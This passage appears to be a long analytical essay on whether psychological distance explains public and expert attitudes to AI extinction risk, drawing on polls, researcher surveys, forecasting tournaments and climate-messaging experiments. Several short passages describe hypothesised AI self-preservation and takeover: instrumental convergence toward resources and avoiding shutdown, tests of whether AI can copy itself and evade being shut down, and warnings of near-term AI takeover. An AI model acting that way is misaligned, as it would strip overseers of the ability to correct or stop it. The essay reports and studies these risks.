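Repeating a survey question in the same words makes change easier to see, because any bias from the wording should stay roughly constant. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

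Psychological distance does not explain this split. AI became more capable and more familiar to everyone in those three years, so if the danger had simply come to feel closer, conservatives should have become more worried too.

Party politics is a more plausible explanation. President Trump has played down fears about AI and resisted calls to slow it down, which gives his opponents a reason to take those fears more seriously and his supporters a reason to dismiss them. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but attitudes have since shifted along party lines.

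Concern about at least one near-term harm has followed a similar pattern. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and that Democrats drove much of the increase. Data centres already use a lot of electricity, so this harm is already occurring. The political divide therefore seems to be about AI as a whole rather than extinction in particular.

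The partisan divide also looks smaller in some surveys. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Clearer Thinking, which compared 16 worries about AI, found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern.

Using AI might make its dangers feel closer, and the 2023 YouGov survey seemed to support this. Of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But early users probably differed from everyone else in other ways, such as how much they read about AI. By August 2026, when far more people were using AI, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about it in general, compared with half of all Americans.

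### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Pollsters can test social distance by asking the same people about AI's effects on society and on themselves. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Asked about the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% expected a negative effect on them personally.

Respondents expected more harm for the more distant group, which may mean that people think of AI's harms as something that happens to others. If so, social distance would be making them complacent about their own lives rather than unaware of harm to others.

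People who expect AI to harm society but not themselves could also be right. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job, everyone could correctly say that it had been bad for society, even though four-fifths of workers had correctly expected to keep their jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Some of those workers will probably turn out to be wrong, but the poll can't show which ones. Age could matter too, because a 70-year-old may expect AI to damage the job market over 20 years without expecting to be working then.

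Another possibility is that people expect AI to have less effect on themselves of any kind, good or bad. Balara (2026) describes a Fox News poll from April that gives figures for both:

| Whose life | AI mostly hurts | AI mostly helps | Neither, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| The voter's own life | 30% | 26% | 44% |

Voters were eight percentage points less likely to say that AI harmed them personally than that it harmed people in general, a gap nearly as large as Pew's. But they were also less likely to say that AI helped them personally, so the balance of opinion was almost the same, at five points negative for people in general and four for the voter. Many voters did not think AI had affected their own lives much either way, but they were not noticeably more optimistic about themselves than about others.

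We learn little from this about extinction, which would kill the respondent along with everyone else. Anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity within 20 years should give Pew the same answer to both questions.

### Concern and salience

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) observes that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low in importance when it appears beside others. This low salience matters because governments respond partly to what voters think is most pressing.

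Very few Americans named AI as the top issue in polls in 2026. In September, the month of the alarming survival polls, 1% of people in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey named computers or technology of any kind as the country's biggest problem, while 30% named the government or poor leadership. Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues, and 1% chose AI as the biggest, compared with 29% for the cost of living. Navigator Research (2026) asked likely voters in closely contested districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI.

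Many more people name AI as a concern when they can choose several issues and are asked to look further ahead. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security.

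| Poll in 2026 | Question | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Most important problem, in people's own words | 1% (all technology) |
| Echelon Insights | Biggest issue | 1% |
| Echelon Insights | Biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% |
| The Argument | Top two issues | 6% |
| Zhang and Johnson | Top concerns for the next five years, 15 countries | Just over a third |

The last figure comes from different countries and a different question, so the time horizon may explain only part of the difference. But it fits the idea that many people see AI as a serious problem that has not fully arrived yet. Ranking a future problem below a present one could be short-sighted or a sensible way to set priorities.

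The countries also differed greatly in how they expected AI to affect society. The United States and Canada were the most pessimistic, and Nigeria was the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. Even so, many respondents described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety.

The results look different from those of a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents ranked AI low among the issues that worried them, although they expected it to make almost everything they cared about worse. The difference is not good evidence that AI's salience rose sharply in a year, because the countries and questions were different, and AI was still close to the bottom of most lists in the United States.

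The Seismic results also suggest that rankings understate some concern about AI. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI may answer "jobs", and someone worried about chatbots and children may answer "education". This probably hides more concern about near-term harms than about extinction, because extinction fits under none of the usual headings.

People can be very concerned about AI and still rank other issues above it. A voter could be very worried about all 16 issues on Echelon's list but would still have only one first choice. Someone with the median views that Coleman and colleagues found would put the chance of extinction at 5% and would put prevention first only if that chance reached 30%. That person could tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned about survival and tell Gallup that something else was more important.

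Low salience also does not show that a problem feels distant. Crime, unemployment and drugs harm people every day, yet in Gallup's September poll crime and unemployment each got 1%, the same as technology, and drugs got less than half a per cent.

### Whether worry about survival changes votes

If worry about extinction affected people's political priorities, voters who thought AI would probably cause it should have ranked AI higher than other voters did. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters held this belief but did not rank AI among their top two issues, while about 2% held it and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, but there is no sign that the belief made much difference.

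Polls from the November midterm elections show the same pattern. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1%, in a Republican polling firm's list of what had driven people's votes. In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

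An issue can decide someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who was very worried about AI but saw no difference between the parties would have had to choose on some other basis.

In local elections in November, voters decided 41 ballot contests about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. The subject was already contentious in those places, but opposition was common elsewhere too. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

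That is almost the same as the 73% who were concerned about human survival. People concerned about data centres could vote against one and expect the vote to matter, while people concerned about human survival had nothing comparable to vote on. Data centres are also physically close, so the election results don't show whether people acted because the harm was near or because they had a way to stop it. A state-wide vote on safety rules for the most advanced AI models would help separate these explanations by giving people a direct way to act on an unprecedented danger.

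### Neglect, exaggeration or neither

In polls, many people accept that AI could destroy humanity but rank it low among their worries. This rules out the simplest version of neglect, in which people barely notice the danger of extinction because nothing like it has happened. Psychic numbing fits the results better, but Robin Hanson's theory that people expect dramatic future conflicts while feeling calm about them predicts the same combination, and Hanson thinks people exaggerate the danger.

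The voters most likely to be neglecting the risk are the quarter who told The Argument that extinction was likely but not a top issue. Taken literally, "likely" means a chance of more than half, or over 4 billion expected deaths if extinction happened to the present population. People who believe this need a strong reason to rank AI low, such as thinking that nothing can be done or that extinction is centuries away. The poll does not show whether these voters have such a reason, and the figure for alien invasion is a reason to doubt that all of them meant what they said.

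It is just as hard to establish that people exaggerate the risk. The 17% who called destruction by AI "almost certain" may well be overrating it, but proving this would require a risk estimate from a source other than public opinion. Even if they are overrating the risk, few of them seem to give AI too much political priority as a result.

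## Surveys and forecasts of AI experts

AI researchers' answers about long-run AI risk depend heavily on the wording of the question, and forecasters who have debated the risk for weeks still disagree by a factor of more than 100. People who build or study AI are an obvious source of independent estimates, and psychological distance should affect them less than most people, because they work with AI every day and know how fast it has changed.

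### All tasks and all jobs

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks some researchers when there will be high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can carry out every occupation.

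The researchers' answers were decades apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports those of 2,778 in 2023. The dates below show when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
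| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The surveys randomly assign researchers to one of two questions about nearly the same outcome, and one group gives much earlier dates than the other. Because the assignment is random, both groups should have about the same beliefs. The question itself must therefore have influenced at least one of the dates, but the survey can't show which one.

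The order of the questions may explain some of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Some researchers may also have estimated when employers would replace all workers, although the question was only about when this would be possible.

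Forecast dates also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording from a 2019 survey in which some researchers had to say how likely high-level machine intelligence was in 10, 20 and 50 years, and others had to say in how many years it would exist with a given probability, such as 10%. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years have tended to imply later dates than those who named the years. The two formats should give matching answers, since someone who answers "20 years" for a 50% chance should also answer "50%" when asked about 20 years.

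People asked to name a year may assume that the machines will arrive eventually, while people asked about the next 10 years may start from what AI can't do yet. Statistical choices also affect the published dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. If a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 35% within 50 years, analysts have to extrapolate the date for a 50% chance from the curve.

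People who know the field also disagree. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. In the 2023 survey, the predicted date for machines to be able to do every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the date for every occupation was 48 years earlier. New systems such as ChatGPT are a good reason to expect faster progress, but they don't explain why one date moved more than three times as far as the other.

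These inconsistencies show that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind for advanced AI. Their answers could be too early or too late, so the inconsistencies don't show that researchers place it too far in the future.

### Wording and the chance of extinction

Estimates of the danger are also inconsistent. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. They asked other researchers for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10%, even though the first question already covered this case.

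A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI in general, because the first is one kind of the second. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, just as mentioning the flight home made travellers willing to pay more for insurance. The average estimates were closer than the medians, at about 16% for any AI catastrophe and 19% for one caused by loss of control. Many people answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median.

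A third version of the question asked about extinction or loss of power within 100 years, and the median answer was again 5%. Either most researchers who take the danger seriously expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit. If they think all of the danger falls within 100 years, few of them can be dismissing it because it is far off.

### Sceptics and the concerned

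In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paired specialists in risks such as AI and nuclear war with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title in an earlier geopolitical tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

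The institute then organised a smaller debate to find out why, which Rosenberg (2025) describes in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

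The concerned group and the sceptics gave much closer forecasts for the next thousand years. The institute asked them for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Timing therefore seems to be a large part of the dispute. If the danger stayed the same every year, the sceptics' 0.12% chance by 2100 would imply about 1.5% over a thousand years, but their estimate was 20 times that. The same calculation for the concerned group gives about 95%, far above their estimate of 40%, so they seem to expect much of the danger this century and a safer future for humanity if it survives.

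But the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes. A sceptic might think there is a 30% chance that AI will make people miserable and almost no chance that it will kill everyone. The institute would have to ask about the same outcome over both periods to measure how much of the dispute is about timing.

The sceptics accepted a substantial chance that AI would eventually do terrible harm but expected it later, so their answers do not look like simple neglect. If they are right, leaving most of the work to later generations may be sensible, since those generations will know much more about the AI they face. At the 1% yearly discount rate that Jones uses, a harm 300 years away also counts for only about 5% as much as the same harm today. Psychological distance would be distorting the sceptics' judgment if they placed the danger centuries away only because it felt unfamiliar.

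### Current dates for advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

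Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%) and does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The experts were also very unsure, giving a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives this century.

The panel also had to predict whether more than half its members would agree that such AI existed, which is slightly different from predicting whether it would exist. A member might expect the technology in 2040 but expect colleagues to disagree until 2045 about whether it had arrived. The institute had already corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after readers pointed out the difference, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

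People inside AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with 10,980 American adults in August. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

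Experience with AI may explain part of this. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's employees and 26% of the public said it cut the time for suitable tasks by at least three-quarters. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to reason alike about what capable AI would do to jobs but disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

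Some experts now think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

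Christiano's warning doesn't necessarily contradict the panel's date of 2050, because AI could become dangerous well before it outperforms top professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. "High risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and one expert's warning is weak evidence of what others think. But it shows that someone who knows the field very well can regard the danger as neither far off nor unlikely.

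### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

If experts tend to see AI as more distant than it is, AI should reach most milestones earlier than they expect. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts were somewhat more accurate. Company leaders expected slightly more progress than occurred.

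The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts disagreed widely even in 2025, when a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

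Todd made similar mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 became outdated even faster. Experts expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

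Superforecasters had made poor forecasts about AI before. In the 2022 tournament, they gave only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They also gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk, which might suggest that they underestimated that risk for the same reason.

That conclusion needs another step. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly:

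chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2100

Suppose a sceptic thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 0.15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.12%. If rapid progress convinces the sceptic that advanced AI is certain to arrive this century, the overall risk rises only to 0.15%. An earlier arrival would also leave less time for safety research and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The sceptic should therefore probably raise the 0.15% estimate too, but test scores in mathematics don't show by how much.

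Most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities expected little change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd found that they were correct. Superforecasters could prove right about extinction for similar reasons, if society adapts to capable AI more easily than AI's critics expect.

It is also unclear whether distance caused the errors. Todd attributes his own to other causes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on tests like FrontierMath, where going from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Most of these forecasts covered the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all of them too low.

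Some forecasters instead expected progress slightly too soon. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. They had spent far more time than most people imagining the near future in detail, so their error fits the idea that vivid detail makes events seem more likely. Their predictions were still closer to the truth than those of most forecasters.

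Experts change their minds when the evidence changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then moved them closer again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but barely moved among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. So experts may sometimes judge AI to be further away than it is, but they seem to correct that error faster than the public does.

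### Which harms researchers put first

AI researchers seldom bring up extinction unless a survey mentions it. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not focused on the existential threat. The team let researchers describe their worries in their own words instead of asking for the probability of a particular disaster, as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) points out.

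Researchers express much more concern when surveys list the dangers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them about 11 possible harms. Of those who answered, 86% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. False information is a near-term harm, but an engineered virus could kill a large part of humanity, so researchers are evidently concerned about more than harms that have already happened.

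Like AI researchers, the public expresses far more concern about AI when asked about it directly than when asked to name their worries unprompted. A simple explanation for both groups is that people volunteer only one or two of their worries. If distance from AI caused the gap, researchers should not show it, since they work on AI.

Researchers' views on policy may be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this because of extinction, job losses or misuse, so the result doesn't measure concern about any one of these risks.

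Expecting larger effects from AI doesn't always make people more worried either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than the public did. Yet 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

### Familiarity with arguments about AI safety

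Researchers may also differ in how much they know about the case for concern. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as more resources and protection from being switched off. The idea suggests how an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned.

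Many experts may dismiss the danger because they have never heard the main argument for it. If so, the cause is lack of information rather than psychological distance, and a short course could fix it. But concern could just as easily lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A better test would be to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the halves some months later.

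Familiarity with the arguments is not enough to produce agreement. The sceptics in the 2023 debate hardly changed their estimates after spending weeks discussing the strongest arguments with people who believed them.

### Who answers and what they have to gain

People who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power at about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the 5% that Grace and colleagues found with a similar question, and lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons for the difference. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, when AI was much more capable.

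AI Impacts' surveys could have a milder version of this problem. Only about 15% of the researchers it invited in 2023 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many of the questions took the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. AI Impacts took steps to avoid this and found no sign that worried researchers were more likely to answer the questions about risk, but this is less reassuring about people who, like Dietterich, never began the survey.

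Experts' careers can bias them toward underestimating or overestimating AI risk. Researchers whose work makes AI more capable have a motive to believe that work is safe, while those paid to prevent catastrophes have a motive to believe catastrophes are likely. Anthropic's employees benefit if customers and investors expect rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to apply for a job there. These biases can arise without dishonesty, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when they want the conclusion to be true.

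Incentives probably don't explain the whole dispute. Superforecasters' reputations depend mostly on being right about ordinary events, so they have little to gain from a low estimate of AI risk. In the 2023 debate, both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed more about what events in the next few years would mean for the rest of the century than about the events themselves.

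## Experiments that change how near or how severe a risk seems

Surveys can't show whether people worry about a danger because it feels close or feel that it is close because they worry. Researchers can test this with experiments in which they give a randomly chosen group a message that makes the danger feel closer, then compare that group with people who did not get the message. Campaigners have long assumed that people do too little about climate change because it seems like something that will happen to strangers, far away, in the future, so climate change has the longest record of such experiments.

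### Whether climate change feels distant

Most people do not seem to see climate change as distant. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world and found that most people thought climate change was happening now and close by. In one poll that Reynolds (2024) describes in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), almost half of Americans believed as early as 1997 that climate change was occurring.

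A danger can feel close without seeming severe, so the wording of poll questions matters for climate change, as it does for AI. In a British poll, only 21% of people thought climate change had already affected them significantly, but some of the others may have believed that the climate was changing in their own town and that the effects there were mild.

People who feel distant from climate change don't always do less about it. Some people in the polls expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves. They tended to support climate policies strongly, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. They may have cared more about distant strangers than about the danger to themselves.

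The review also covered 30 experiments designed to make climate change feel closer. Malay Mail (2023) reports that 25 of them did not show that this made people more engaged. Counting failures is a crude method, though, because a small experiment can easily miss a small effect.

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, combined the results of 34 experiments with 57,855 participants. The average correlation between reducing psychological distance and taking climate action was .03, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.06.

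Experiments that try to reduce how distant people feel hardly change what they do, but in studies that simply measured this feeling, it predicted action fairly well. Langlais and colleagues combined 40 of these studies and found that people who felt more distant took less action, with a correlation of −.24, or an effect size of about 0.5.

Something else may cause both the feeling that a risk is distant and the failure to act on it. For example, a person who distrusts climate scientists will probably say that the danger is remote and do nothing about it. Reading about a local flood won't necessarily make that person trust scientists.

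Messages can also fail to make people feel closer to a risk. This happened in *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (Zhang, Xu and McCauley, 2025), in which 472 Texans read about either a recent disaster in Texas or climate change further away. Which text they read made no significant difference to how distant climate change felt or how willing they were to act. But participants who felt closer to climate change were more willing to act, whichever text they had read. Many of the Texans had probably lived through extreme weather recently, so climate change may have already felt close before they read the local text.

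Methods that reduce several kinds of distance at once may work better, since Langlais and colleagues found larger effects in experiments that used them. In an exploratory analysis, the correlation rose above .10 under the best conditions, which is an effect size of at least 0.2. That figure is for intentions, which people often fail to act on.

### A test in 63 countries

The most impressive evidence for reducing distance comes from Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to reduce distance had four steps:

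1. People read that climate change was already harming every region of the world.
2. They read about two recent disasters in their own region. Americans, for example, read about a record heat wave and two hurricanes.
3. They picked out which parts of life climate change affected from a list, then learned that every item was correct.
4. They described how these effects would change life for them, their family and their community, imagining that it was all happening today.

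A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

This exercise strengthened belief in climate change more than any of the other ten, but it raised belief by only 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (with a 94% probability that the true figure is between 1.6 and 2.9). Average belief was already about 86, so most people could not have moved much higher. The effect was larger among people who had been unsure.

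Part of the increase may have nothing to do with distance. One of the four statements on the belief scale was that human activities are causing climate change, and people had read at the start of the exercise that there was no doubt about this. Some may have accepted what they had just read.

Stronger belief also did not lead people to do more. At the end of the survey, participants could have up to eight real trees planted by completing pages of a tedious number-search task. The exercise appeared to reduce the number of trees planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues point out that the exercises with this effect took the longest, so people may have wanted to finish. They also suggest that vivid descriptions of climate disasters could make planting a tree seem futile. If so, making AI risk feel closer might also discourage people unless they learn of something useful they can do.

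A different exercise, writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in about 2055, raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 points. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, consider this further evidence for reducing psychological distance, because the letter makes future people feel socially closer. But participants also had to describe what they had done for the planet and how they wanted later generations to remember them. Some may have supported climate policies afterwards to live up to their letters.

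Nobel and Hiscox also tested real behaviour. Before the 2023 wildfire season, an Australian bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in areas prone to wildfires. Half of the emails named the customer's suburb and half were generic. A link to learn how to protect their home was clicked by 0.96% of customers whose email named their suburb and 0.48% of the others. Naming the suburb doubled the click rate but added only about one click for every 200 emails.

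Homeowners can also clear their own gutters and benefit directly, so seeing their suburb named gives them a good reason to pay attention. People can't protect themselves individually from human extinction, so an AI safety campaign would ask them to support a law or a treaty. That is closer to asking them to cut carbon emissions than to prepare for a fire.

Making a risk seem closer could change what people base their judgments on without changing the judgments themselves. In the two experiments in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism, while those who thought about it as near relied more on their fear. If so, a message about nearness would work mainly on people who are already afraid. But the pattern appeared only with the fear that people reported, not when researchers tried to induce fear, so the evidence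 that fear was responsible is weak.

### Personalised stories about unfamiliar risks

The climate results may not apply to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades and many have firm opinions on it, while far fewer have thought carefully about losing control of AI. Messages that make a risk seem close may have more effect when the subject is less familiar.

*The As-If Machine* provides some evidence for this in experiments on cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Participants filled in a form about their lives, and an AI system used their answers to write the opening of a story in which the event happened to them. In the science story, they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Participants then continued the story themselves for about six minutes, and the system suggested phrases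 when they paused.

Compared with expert-written texts, the stories increased felt closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. They also shifted policy attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

The researchers think people's views on science funding were harder to change because they were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject shifted their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations, while better-informed people hardly changed theirs.

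The difference could also come from the materials. The expert text about science told the story of a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so people were comparing a benefit of research with the harm from cutting it. The text about satellites described an attack, as the personalised stories did. The measures differed as well. One of the two questions about science asked how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about future cuts is unlikely to change the answer.

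The satellite experiment included seven questions about priorities but did not measure worry separately. Compared with the expert text, the stories raised the importance people gave to satellite cybersecurity by 0.50 standard deviations and support for spending on it by 0.51. Willingness to oppose cuts, for example by voting against a candidate who had made them, rose by 0.41.

These are large effects for a few minutes of writing, but closeness may not be the whole explanation. About a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite stories were about learning how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. If that new information changed participants' attitudes, an ordinary list of facts might have worked just as well.

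Personalised stories about human extinction might be harder to believe. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite stories, making up 37% of the substantive criticisms. One participant called their story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted.

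### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of long-run AI risk draws concern away from near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace this distraction claim to several sources, including the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised and a *Scientific American* article from the same year by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender. As Hoes and Gilardi summarise it, the critics say that speculation about future AI diverts attention from harms already demonstrated, such as discrimination, and that this suits technology companies.

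The claim that talking about extinction by AI distracts people from harms they can see is hard to reconcile with the argument that people neglect distant dangers. If extinction stirs little feeling because it is remote and abstract, talking about it should not distract them. Both could still be true, because most of the public might ignore extinction while journalists and ministers, who hear about it more often, give it too much time.

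In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction and other catastrophes from AI, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various effects of AI. Hoes and Gilardi changed the wording of the questions between experiments, partly because they decided that their first question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

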